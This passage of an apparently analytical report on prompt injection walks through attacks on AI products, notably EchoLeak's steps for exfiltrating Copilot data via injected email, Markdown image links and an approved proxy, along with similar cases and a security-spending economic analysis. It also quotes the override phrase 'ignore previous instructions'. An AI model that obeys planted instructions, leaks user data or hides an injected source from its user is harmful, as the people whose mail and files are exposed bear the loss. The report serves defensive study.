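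The flaw kept appearing in other products. Willison noted in January 2024 that Amazon had stopped its Q assistant from outputting any links. GitHub later stopped Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted domains, and Willison called that case "yet another example of the same vulnerability we see time and time again". Both rules work however the attacker words the injection, but each protects only the product that has it. In January 2026, 33 months after Samoilenko's article became public, Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) reported that the security firm PromptArmor had found the technique working on the page where OpenAI's customers read their applications' logs. Even if a customer's chatbot withheld a malicious answer from the user, the image would still load when a developer opened the log.

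### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Microsoft released it to businesses on 1 November 2023 (Devine, 2023, *Microsoft 365 Copilot is generally available*). When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Anyone outside the company can add text to the material Copilot searches by emailing the employee.

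Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months taking Copilot apart. In January 2025, they reported to Microsoft that a single email could steal data from it. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw has the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. Their own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack went as follows:

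1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it, whatever the employee asks about.
2. Microsoft runs incoming text through a classifier that looks for injections. The email gets past it because its instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention an AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the email's instruction to take the most sensitive information in its input and put it into an image address.
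4. Microsoft's code deletes outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognises only the usual way of writing them. The email has the model use a less common way.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A content security policy blocks unknown sites, so the address points instead to a Microsoft Teams service, which is on the approved list and fetches any web address it receives. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server and delivers the data.

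The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything. The employee never had to open the email or click on anything.

Ravia lists four safeguards that failed here: the classifier, the link removal, the content security policy and Copilot's source citations. The classifier failed as classifiers usually do against an attacker who adapts. The link removal and the security policy are deterministic controls, but they covered only the link formats and sites that their programmers had thought of. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft's safeguards failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". That explains the classifier's failure, but not why an approved service would forward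 a request to any address on the internet. Aim sells guardrails for AI agents, so it had an interest in presenting the flaw as a new problem that needs new tools.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a paper by two outside academics, overstates the attack's novelty by calling it the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a production system. Rehberger had already extracted data from Bing Chat in 2023, also through an image that loaded by itself, and emails from Copilot itself in 2024. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file or allowed the theft of only certain data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit. Microsoft says that nobody used EchoLeak against customers.

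### Computing the gap

Data theft through automatically loaded images, the technique used in EchoLeak, was public by April 2023. Microsoft had a working countermeasure by June 2023, when it restricted images in Bing Chat, but the Copilot it released that November was still vulnerable. Aim reported EchoLeak 21 months after the technique became public, and Microsoft finished fixing it after 25 months, in May 2025. The avoidable exposure therefore lasted at most 18 months, from Copilot's release to the completed fix.

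These numbers depend on how "the technique" is defined. They are right if it means getting data out through an automatically loaded image. If it means combining this particular link format with this particular Teams service, Aim discovered it in January 2025 and Microsoft had no warning. But any developer could use a definition that narrow as an excuse, because every new attack differs from earlier ones in some detail.

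The broader definition seems fairer here. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It got past Microsoft's filter with reference-style links, an ordinary part of Markdown, which Copilot uses to format its answers. A tester who knew the 2023 attack and had read a description of Markdown could have tried such links in an afternoon. Getting a trusted server to fetch an attacker's address is also an old trick in web security. So Copilot failed the known-attack standard, although it did block the simplest form of the attack.

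Microsoft had deployed a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites before Aim's attack, which is more than OpenAI had for most of 2023. But the list had become much looser than the one for Bing Chat. The version that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, and 11 of them approve every address under a domain. Copilot probably needs a longer list than a search chatbot because it shows content from many Office services, but each entry gives attackers another place to look for a service that forwards requests.

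Microsoft also took a while to respond, attempting a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that the total time was on the "(very) high side", partly because Aim had to wait for the right teams to get involved and learn about this kind of flaw. That is a poor excuse, because Rehberger had shown Microsoft in February 2024, eleven months before Aim's report, that a malicious email could steal data from the same product.

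### The same product before and after the fix

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes that earlier attack. An email or shared document contained instructions for Copilot to search for other emails, such as those containing login codes. Copilot then showed a harmless-looking link whose address contained the stolen text in invisible characters, and the user had to click it. In January 2024, Rehberger reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. It opened a case after he demonstrated the full theft in February. By 2 July, his attack no longer worked, apparently because Copilot had stopped showing links. He asked Microsoft what it had changed and got no answer.

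If the 2024 fix was to remove links, EchoLeak got past it by writing the link differently. The fix for EchoLeak appears to have been just as narrow. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping links in this format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers.

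Three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot have become public since then. The first used Mermaid, a notation for drawing diagrams from text, to make a diagram with a clickable link. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* says researcher Adam Logue reported the complete attack on 15 August 2025. By September, Microsoft had removed clickable links from these diagrams.

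Rehberger found another in a feature that displayed small web pages inside the chat. He first noticed the feature in September or October 2025, after the EchoLeak fix. Its programmers evidently knew about the image problem, because the feature removed ordinary images. But it didn't remove style instructions, which can make a browser load a background picture or a font from another site. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he stole an email this way when a user opened a malicious Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. He reported the flaw (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026.

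Rehberger also found that Word, Excel and SharePoint applied different lists of approved sites. The lists were stricter about images than about fonts, so a fix in one place could still allow the same request in another. He says Google and OpenAI have a more general measure, which loads an address automatically only if it already appears in a public search index. An address containing somebody's stolen email won't be in the index. He says an attacker can still leak small amounts of data, but he recommends the measure and doesn't think Microsoft uses it in Copilot.

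The most recent attack, SearchLeak, is harder to excuse. The victim clicks a link to a real Microsoft address that contains instructions for Copilot's search box. Copilot searches the victim's mail and starts writing an answer with an image in it. Microsoft's code neutralised such images only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already sent the request. The request went to Bing's image search, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. Taler (2026), whose employer Varonis discovered the attack, notes in *SearchLeak* that this forwarding flaw belongs to a class more than a decade old.

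Bing was on the list that Ravia published in June 2025. Microsoft had just dealt with one approved service that forwarded requests, so it had good reason to check the others, but a year later one of them still forwarded requests. The one-click method wasn't new either. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis had reported a similar attack on the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. It has fixed the flaw and says it found no evidence of malicious use.

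### ZombieAgent, PleaseFix and Manus

Gruss warned in June 2025 that other vendors' agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, might have the basic flaw behind EchoLeak, which he described as handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Attacks on three other products suggest he was right to look beyond Microsoft, although a malicious instruction can make some of these agents do more than others.

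The security firm Radware showed that the ZombieAgent attack worked on ChatGPT. An email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT send data out while reading the inbox. The attack relied on a feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's email, calendar and storage, which OpenAI moved out of beta in December 2025. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes two further uses. An attacker could store an instruction in ChatGPT's memory so that it lasted beyond the conversation, or have ChatGPT send the attack on from the victim's inbox. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that attacks could spread by email in this way.

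OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, so the finished feature was exposed for about two weeks at most. Any exposure during the beta would add to that. Radware reported the date of the fix but not what OpenAI changed, so outsiders can't tell from the date alone whether OpenAI blocked one attack route or all of them.

The PleaseFix attack affected Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends a calendar invitation. If the victim accepts it and later asks Comet to summarise it or prepare for the meeting, instructions in the invitation can make the agent search the victim's computer for files with names such as "passwords" and send out what it finds. Zenity, which discovered the attack, also showed a version that took passwords from a password manager. TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks, and no explicit request* quotes Zenity describing the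 fix as a hard block that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the prompt contains, while still letting the user open them in the browser.

This fix blocks a whole class of attacks, since no rewording of an invitation can get the agent to open a local file. It doesn't stop the injection itself, and blocking local files would not alone protect a password manager. It is still the clearest fix in this group, because an outsider can tell exactly what it covers and test it. Perplexity could have included this ordinary access rule from the beginning.

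Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail, had a safeguard to detect malicious instructions in emails and warn the user. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed the agent a small program disguised in an unusual style of JavaScript. Manus decoded the program and ran it on its server before warning the user. The program was harmless, but a real attacker's would have done its damage before the warning appeared. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* says that Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and that the attack no longer works.

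Disguising instructions was already a known technique. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that simple encodings get past most filters. This particular disguise was unusual enough that a developer might well have missed it in testing, but a rule against running code from an email without the user's approval doesn't depend on recognising it.

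### The dates side by side

The table below lists these cases, with a dash where the accounts named above don't give a detail. In the last three cases, the countermeasure is an access rule or an approval step, both of which programmers could already build before LLM products existed.

| Case | Technique published | Countermeasure available | Feature shipped | Flaw reported | Flaw fixed | What the fix closed |
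|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, images | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 | by Apr 2023 | 8 Apr 2023 | 15 Jun 2023 | Images from all but a few sites |
| ChatGPT, images | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 | by Mar 2023 | early Apr 2023 | Dec 2023, in part | Some images, web version only |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, invisible text in links | Apr 2023 | Jan 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan–Feb 2024 | by Jul 2024 | Apparently links in one format |
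| EchoLeak | Apr 2023 | Jun 2023 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | One route |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, diagrams | Apr 2023 | Jan 2024 | — | 15 Aug 2025 | by Sep 2025 | Links in diagrams |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, web page preview | Apr 2023 | Jun 2023 | by Oct 2025 | 16 Oct 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | One route |
| SearchLeak | Jun 2025 | Jun 2025 | — | — | by Jun 2026 | — |
| ZombieAgent | 2023 | before 2023 | Dec 2025 | — | 16 Dec 2025 | — |
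| PleaseFix | 2023 | before 2023 | — | — | — | Local files, for any prompt |
| Manus | 2023 | before 2023 | — | — | by 2026 | — |

The "technique published" column uses the broad definition throughout. SearchLeak's technique, sending a request through an approved Microsoft service, became public in Ravia's account of EchoLeak. Samoilenko's article also covered links that leak data when the user clicks them, so the technique date for the link cases is also April 2023. Their countermeasure date is January 2024, when Amazon's removal of links became public.

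For the attacks with complete dates, the avoidable exposure was at most about two months for Bing Chat, five or six months for the web page preview, eight for ChatGPT's images and 18 for EchoLeak. The rows aren't independent because half of them concern one product.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Some attacks on AI products look like prompt injection but have a different cause, so they don't belong in the table. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that begin when the user clicks, but its code never checked that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity,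 or critical if the user had switched on a mode in which Claude acts without asking.

In this attack, the model receives a task that Anthropic wrote and carries it out as intended, so nobody has to trick it with hidden text. Training the model to resist injections would not help, and neither would a classifier on web pages. The solution is ordinary code that checks the click. This case therefore shouldn't count in judging how well Anthropic defends against prompt injection, but it should count in deciding whether to install the extension, because leaked mail harms the user whichever kind of flaw caused the leak.

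Most real attacks lie somewhere between the two. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component with an ordinary weakness, rather than creating the underlying flaw itself. EchoLeak fits this description well, since it needed both an injection and a Teams service that forwarded requests. A developer can try to stop this kind of theft by blocking the injection or by fixing the weak component, and the second defense doesn't depend on the model.

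### Studies with a denominator

Ten incidents can't show how common such flaws are, because nobody knows how many products researchers attacked without success. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing products in advance and reporting every result.

In the best-known test, from 2023, researchers built an attack method called HouYi and tried it on 36 real applications that used LLMs. They found 31 of them susceptible, or 86 percent. HouYi is a black-box attack, which needs no access to a product's internals, so the result shows what an outsider could do at the time. Providers have since trained their models on injections, and products have gained new safeguards, but they have also gained access to inboxes and files. It isn't clear whether the share would be higher or lower today, or how much a successful attack on each of the 36 would have mattered.

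Several later studies give counts, but few count deployed products. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite LLMSmith, a project that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks; 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers. Frameworks are toolkits for building applications, and an application may not use the vulnerable part. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also ran five attack scenarios on seven models, but in an application they wrote for the experiment. The attacks succeeded much more often on some models than on others, so the same careless code can be more dangerous with one model than with another.

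Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies on coding assistants. One of these, AIShellJack, tested 314 injections planted in the configuration files of code projects. Between 41 and 84 percent worked, depending on the attacker's goal, and data theft succeeded most often. These are percentages of attacks, so they describe the few tools the researchers tested and not coding tools in general. Another project in the review, IDEsaster, found more than 30 vulnerabilities in major coding tools, but there is no total to compare that number with.

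The review's totals are unreliable. It gives the number of attack techniques as 42 in one place and 31 in another, and the number of defences as 18 and then 12. Maloyan and Namiot also report that 73 percent of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one security boundary, but they say they ran no experiments of their own to replicate the attacks. Their platform comparison covers five products, and no whole number of them makes 73 percent. Some of the numbers they take from Nasr and colleagues are also wrong, such as 89 percent instead of 71 for adaptive attacks on PIGuard.

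The HouYi study would be worth repeating on current products. A new version would need to fix its list of products in advance, allow the same number of attempts on each, and report separately whether the attacker could do anything harmful after a successful injection.

### What published failures can prove

A working attack proves that the version tested, with the settings the researchers used, could fail in that way, however many attacks were blocked elsewhere. One demonstration is therefore enough to show that a product did not block a known technique it was supposed to block.

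Published attacks are much weaker evidence for comparing products, because researchers examine some products more closely than others. Suppose one assistant has 20 exploitable flaws and another has four. If researchers find and publish a tenth of the flaws in the first and half of those in the second, both have two published incidents. Microsoft 365 Copilot holds valuable business data and has many users, so it attracts more attention than a small company's email assistant, which may have no published incidents only because nobody has tried to attack it.

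Selection also affects the dates of the fixes. Aim published nothing about EchoLeak until Microsoft had fully fixed it, and Rehberger held back his 2024 attack at Microsoft's request. If researchers generally do this, the flaws that become public are mostly ones a developer has already fixed, and flaws that a developer is still working on or has decided to leave alone are underrepresented. A table of incidents can therefore make developers look more responsive than they are. It can also make products look worse than they are, because it leaves out failed attacks.

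A quick fix is some evidence of effort, because it shows that somebody received the report, understood it and had the authority to change the product. Speed is most informative when two developers faced the same flaw at the same time, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in April 2023. In other cases, it is hard to interpret. Removing links from one kind of diagram takes less work than checking every outgoing request in every Office program, so a developer that makes small repairs will have shorter response times than one that solves the underlying problem. Response time also depends on the starting date. Microsoft's response to the invisible characters looks a few weeks slower when counted from the report it closed in January 2024 than from the full demonstration in February.

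Repeated failures are more informative than a single one. Between 2024 and 2026, five different ways of getting data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot became public. In each, Copilot produced output that made a browser or server contact an outside address. Heavy attention from researchers helps explain why outsiders know about five, but not why the later ones worked after Microsoft had fixed the earlier ones. Most likely, Microsoft was repairing individual features and formats and had no single check on everything leaving the product. This also fits Rehberger's finding that different Office programs had different lists of approved sites.

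Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all five incidents, so they don't show how secure Copilot is today. They do give prospective customers a reason to ask Microsoft whether one rule now covers every address that Copilot's output can make a browser or server contact. A developer with such a rule can state it and let outsiders test it, as Perplexity's block on local files shows.

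## How product teams decide what to spend on securing LLM features

A single rule for every address that Copilot can contact would take longer to build than Microsoft's separate fixes, and it could break features that customers already use. Microsoft has to decide whether the rule is worth the money and the delay.

### What the safeguards cost

Suppose the developer of the inbox assistant plans to launch it on 1 March. In January, a tester sends the assistant an email that makes it forward a password reset. The team could postpone the launch, ship the assistant without the ability to send email, have a second model check each action, or ask the user to approve every message. A delay would lose sales, perhaps to a competitor that didn't wait. The other options would cost money or make the assistant less convenient for as long as the product runs.

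A team that uses a second model to check the assistant's actions pays for every check. If 100,000 users each have the assistant take ten actions a day, checking them all adds a million model calls a day. At a tenth of a cent per call, that comes to $365,000 a year, and users wait a little longer for each action.

False alarms are a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose the product screens 2 million emails a day and one in 100,000 contains an injection. A classifier that catches 90 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails will catch 18 injections a day and flag about 20,000 harmless emails, or about 1,100 for each injection it catches. Customers will complain about the false alarms, which gives the team a reason to make the classifier less sensitive, and it will then miss more attacks.

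Restrictions take away things the product could do, as FIDES did with many banking tasks. Customers notice at once if the assistant can't write to a new client, but nobody notices an attack that failed, so a team that judges its work by how much people use the product will see the drawbacks of a restriction and not its benefit.

These costs continue after launch. Writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says a company can't solve indirect prompt injection and move on. The budget has to cover new tests and repairs every year.

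It is also often unclear who should pay. The provider can train the model to resist prompt injection, the developer writes the code around it, and the customer may choose which accounts to connect. Training protects every product built on the model, so it makes sense for the provider to do it once. But the provider doesn't know which tools each developer will give the model, and a developer may assume the provider has dealt with the problem.

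Responsibility can be just as unclear inside a company. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn't* cites a survey by the technology company SandboxAQ in which 10 percent of companies had a dedicated AI security team. Most left the job to their ordinary IT or security staff, who may know little about prompt injection. The people who built the feature know more, but they also have to meet a launch date.

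### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a simple way to calculate how much a company should spend. Their model has these quantities:

- L is the potential loss. It equals tλ, where t is the probability that somebody attacks and λ is the money lost if the attack succeeds.
- v is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
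- z is the additional spending on security.
- v/(αz + 1)^β is the vulnerability that remains after that spending. The numbers α (above 0) and β (at least 1) describe how much protection each dollar buys.

Before any spending, the expected loss is vL. The company should choose the z that makes the total of its spending and its remaining expected loss,

z + vL/(αz + 1)^β,

as small as possible. Each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. With β = 1, that happens when

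αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

Suppose a hypothetical product has an expected loss vL of $2 million, with β = 1 and α = 0.00001 per dollar. At this α, the first $100,000 of spending halves the vulnerability, and $300,000 reduces it to a quarter of its original level. The square root of αvL, which is 20, is about 4.47, so the best amount to spend is (4.47 − 1)/0.00001, or about $347,000. This reduces the expected loss to $2 million/4.47, or about $447,000. Spending more would be a mistake, because each additional dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

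Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always below vL/e, about 37 percent of the expected loss, when the remaining vulnerability follows either this formula or a second one, v^(αz + 1). In the example, that limit is about $736,000. With β = 1, the limit is lower, at 25 percent of vL, or $500,000.

The 37 percent limit assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for other formulas. Some of the best protections for LLM products require one large expense, such as rebuilding the assistant so that the planning model never reads email, and half a redesign may protect nobody. Suppose the full redesign would remove the whole $2 million expected loss. If the company instead bought security in small amounts, the lowest total it could reach for spending plus remaining expected loss would be $794,000,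 so the redesign is worth buying at any price below that. At $780,000, the redesign would cost 39 percent of the expected loss, and a manager who treated 37 percent as a general rule would wrongly reject it.

### When other people bear the loss

So far we have assumed that the developer bears the full cost of anything that goes wrong. But when an assistant leaks a customer's mail, most of the harm may fall on the customer and the people who wrote to them. The developer may lose only some sales and goodwill.

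If the developer bears a quarter of the loss, its own expected loss is $500,000 instead of $2 million, and it does best by spending about $124,000. The total expected loss is then about $894,000, twice what it would be if the developer bore all of it. The table compares the costs at four levels of spending, in thousands of dollars.

| Spending on security | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus the whole loss | Spending plus the developer's quarter |
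|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 124 | 894 | 1,018 | 347 |
| 347 | 447 | 794 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1,182 | 1,045 |

Raising its spending from $124,000 to $347,000 would leave the developer $112,000 worse off, even though everyone together would gain $224,000. The developer would also refuse to pay more than $347,000 for the redesign, although the redesign is worth up to $794,000 to everyone together. If the developer bore 5 percent of the loss or less, it would do best to spend nothing.

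So a developer can understand the risk and still leave a product badly protected. To predict how much a developer will spend, a customer should find out what the developer would lose if the product leaked data, for example through refunds or cancelled contracts. Gordon and Loeb left such incentives out of their model and recommended studying them in later work.

### Where the model fits LLM features badly

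A team rarely knows v. Gordon and Loeb say that no simple procedure exists for finding the probability of an attack or of its success, and LLM products make this harder because the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's budget. In the example, the best spending would be $124,000 if the true vL were a quarter of the team's estimate, and $794,000 if it were four times the estimate. The formula gives an exact figure even when the estimate is uncertain, so a team should run it on several estimates.

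The model also treats v as a property of the product that attackers can't change. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they left out how attackers respond to new defences. This is a serious omission for prompt injection, because most defences did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. A team that tests only fixed attacks will overestimate α, the protection it gets for its money. If α is really a tenth of the assumed value, the team will spend its $347,000 expecting a remaining loss of $447,000, but the actual loss will be about $1.48 million.

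Once the team discovers this, the recommended spending under the formula rises slightly, to about $414,000. But if α is only a twentieth of the assumed value, the recommended spending is zero, because this kind of defence no longer pays for itself. A weak defence can therefore justify a bigger budget or none, depending on how weak it is.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula gives a similar result. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero when the vulnerability v is below about 0.1, because the product is already safe enough, or above about 0.7, because any affordable improvement would be too small. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a company should consider how much each dollar reduces the loss, rather than simply spending the most on whatever is most vulnerable.

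A team whose assistant obeys almost any injection still has reason to act. In the model, spending reduces only the vulnerability v, but a developer can also reduce λ, the damage from a successful attack, by removing the assistant's access to passwords or its ability to send email. The expected loss is the product of t, v and λ, so halving the damage helps as much as halving the vulnerability.

Limiting access also protects against accidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) discusses an OWASP report and a case in which an agent did harm without an attacker. The accident involved the same permissions that an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. A team that counts only attacks when it estimates λ and t will therefore undervalue tight permissions.

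### A market for lemons

Customers could correct some of this by paying more for safer products, but only if they can tell which products are safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what happens when they can't. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who stop selling, so the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

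Suppose customers would pay $12 a month for a hardened email assistant and $8 for an ordinary one, and hardening costs the developer $3 a month per customer. Hardening is worth doing because customers value it at $4. But if they can't tell the products apart and believe that half are hardened, they will pay about $10 for either. A developer that skips the hardening saves $3 and charges the same price. As more developers do this, customers expect less and the price falls towards $8. Eventually nobody sells the hardened product, although customers would have paid enough to cover the hardening.

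A launch date makes this worse, because customers can see a new feature in a demonstration but can't see the month a team spent testing it with attacks. Developers can also spend money on defenses that merely look effective. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" works well in a demonstration, even if an attacker can get past it by rewording the attack.

Some developers still have reason to invest in security under Akerlof's argument. A large, well-known company has more reputation to lose from a public failure than an obscure start-up, and a big customer can demand tests before it buys. OpenAI built its automated attacker for Atlas even though customers can't measure how much it helps. The argument applies best to smaller developers whose customers have no security staff. It also implies that a developer that has secured its product has good reason to let outsiders check it.

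### How much attackers are trying

In the model, t is the probability of an attack, and there is now some evidence about it for the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the scan of 1.2 billion addresses mentioned earlier. The researchers searched about half of a public archive of web pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. They found 12,075 injections on only 285 hosts.

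Website operators had put 81 percent of the injections on their own sites, often to interfere with bots that copy their content. Most of the injections don't look like attempts to steal from anyone. The most common template in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection, which includes results from two other search services, is an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to expose AI bots, and 1,500 to promote somebody's reputation.

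Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing these injections. Smaller models obeyed them up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input kept the page's structure. A developer that converts web pages to plain text may therefore be making injections more effective, and keeping the structure is a cheap change to test.

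The count is a minimum because the search covered only known phrases on public pages. The low success rates apply to crude injections that nobody had adapted to the tested models, so they are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Google scanned the same kind of archive and reported similar results in April 2026. Many of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers or attempts to rank higher in search results. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The 32 percent rise in malicious injections over three months comes from this scan. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality.

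Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint searched for live attacks and found ten. One contained complete instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another was meant to make a coding tool delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the repeated templates on different sites as a sign of organised tools.

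Another security firm, Zscaler, looked for signs that an attack had made any money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that pretended to offer a software library and used hidden text to tell AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars, perhaps to stay within an agent's spending limit. Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models, and the agent paid with four of them. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee.

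The attack was live and worked on some models in a test, but there was no sign that it had earned anything. A team should expect to see this early in a new kind of crime, but would also see it if the crime were unprofitable. A few successful thefts would show which is true, but a developer would do better not to wait for them.

### What criminals are selling

Reports from criminal forums suggest growing interest in prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, says the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed forums developing and advertising tools for indirect injection. The tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. But with a working tool, an attacker wouldn't need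 much skill, and $150 is little compared with what the contents of a business inbox may be worth.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports findings from Bitsight, which sells threat intelligence and followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, rose by 67 percent, while talk about AI in general rose by 45 percent. Readers can't tell from the combined figure how much of the rise concerned injection, since criminals also use agents for their own work.

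Bitsight also found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. The tool isn't specifically for prompt injection, but stolen keys would make any attack that needs many model calls cheaper, and so weaken defences that rely on attackers running out of money.

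Proofpoint, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Bitsight all sell security products or information, so they benefit when the threat looks large. Several of their findings are modest, which is more notable given that incentive. Zscaler reported that the wallet held no matching payments, and Forcepoint found no coordinated campaign.

### What companies say they spend

Surveys show roughly how many companies have organised any defence, but they seldom measure what a product team spends. In SandboxAQ's survey, fewer than 30 percent of security leaders said they had assessed the risk of their AI deployments, and 6 percent said they had any AI security controls in place. Marc Manzano, who runs the company's cybersecurity group, presented the results.

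Pynt's *The GenAI Application Security Report* surveyed 250 engineering and security leaders in North America and Europe. Three-quarters of their organisations used LLMs in features for customers, and nearly half had MCP connections in live products. A quarter were still adopting security tools for those connections. Pynt sells security testing. A company without a dedicated tool may still have restricted its connections in ordinary code.

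In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15 percent of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Lakera sells protection for generative AI systems. The 15 percent includes data leaks and biased outputs as well as prompt injection, so we can't use it to estimate t or λ.

According to IBM figures in the OWASP report, only 37 percent of organisations have a policy on shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Such policies govern what employees use, so a developer could have an excellent one and still ship a product that leaks email.

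Together these surveys make it plausible that many companies deploy LLM features before organising security for them. They don't show that any particular product is weak, or what a sensible budget would be. Respondents also interpret the questions differently. One might count an approval button as an AI security control, while another might count only a product bought for the purpose.

Records of repairs would be better evidence than opinions. When a company pays specialists to attack its product in a penetration test, the share of serious flaws it later fixes shows what it was willing to pay for once it knew about them. But a testing firm can count only its own clients, who cared enough to order a test, and it may earn more by reporting that many flaws remain. The share may also be low because the developer can't fix a weakness in somebody else's model and has limited the damage instead.

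### The 73 percent and 34.7 percent figures

Articles about prompt injection often claim that 73 percent of AI systems in use are vulnerable, but several give conflicting sources for the number.

*The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026) gives the 73 percent figure without naming a source. An article by ENERGENAI, a company that says it develops an autonomous AI security analyst, credits "OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10", but the current list in early 2026 was the 2025 edition. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) cites that edition for its threat categories but credits the 73 percent to Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. None of them identifies the systems tested or the attacks that counted as a success, so the figure has no established origin and can't serve as a measurement. Maloyan and Namiot's claim about 73 percent of "tested platforms" concerns security boundaries, and it has its own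 problems.

Even a genuine percentage would mean little unless readers knew which products the researchers attacked and how many attempts they made.

None of the three articles explains the companion figure, that 34.7 percent of organisations have defences against prompt injection. ENERGENAI puts the share of teams reporting such defences at 67 percent, while SandboxAQ's figure for any AI security controls is 6 percent. The figures most likely differ because they count different things as a defence. To interpret any of them, an outsider needs to know who answered and what counted as a yes.

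### Whether low spending was reasonable

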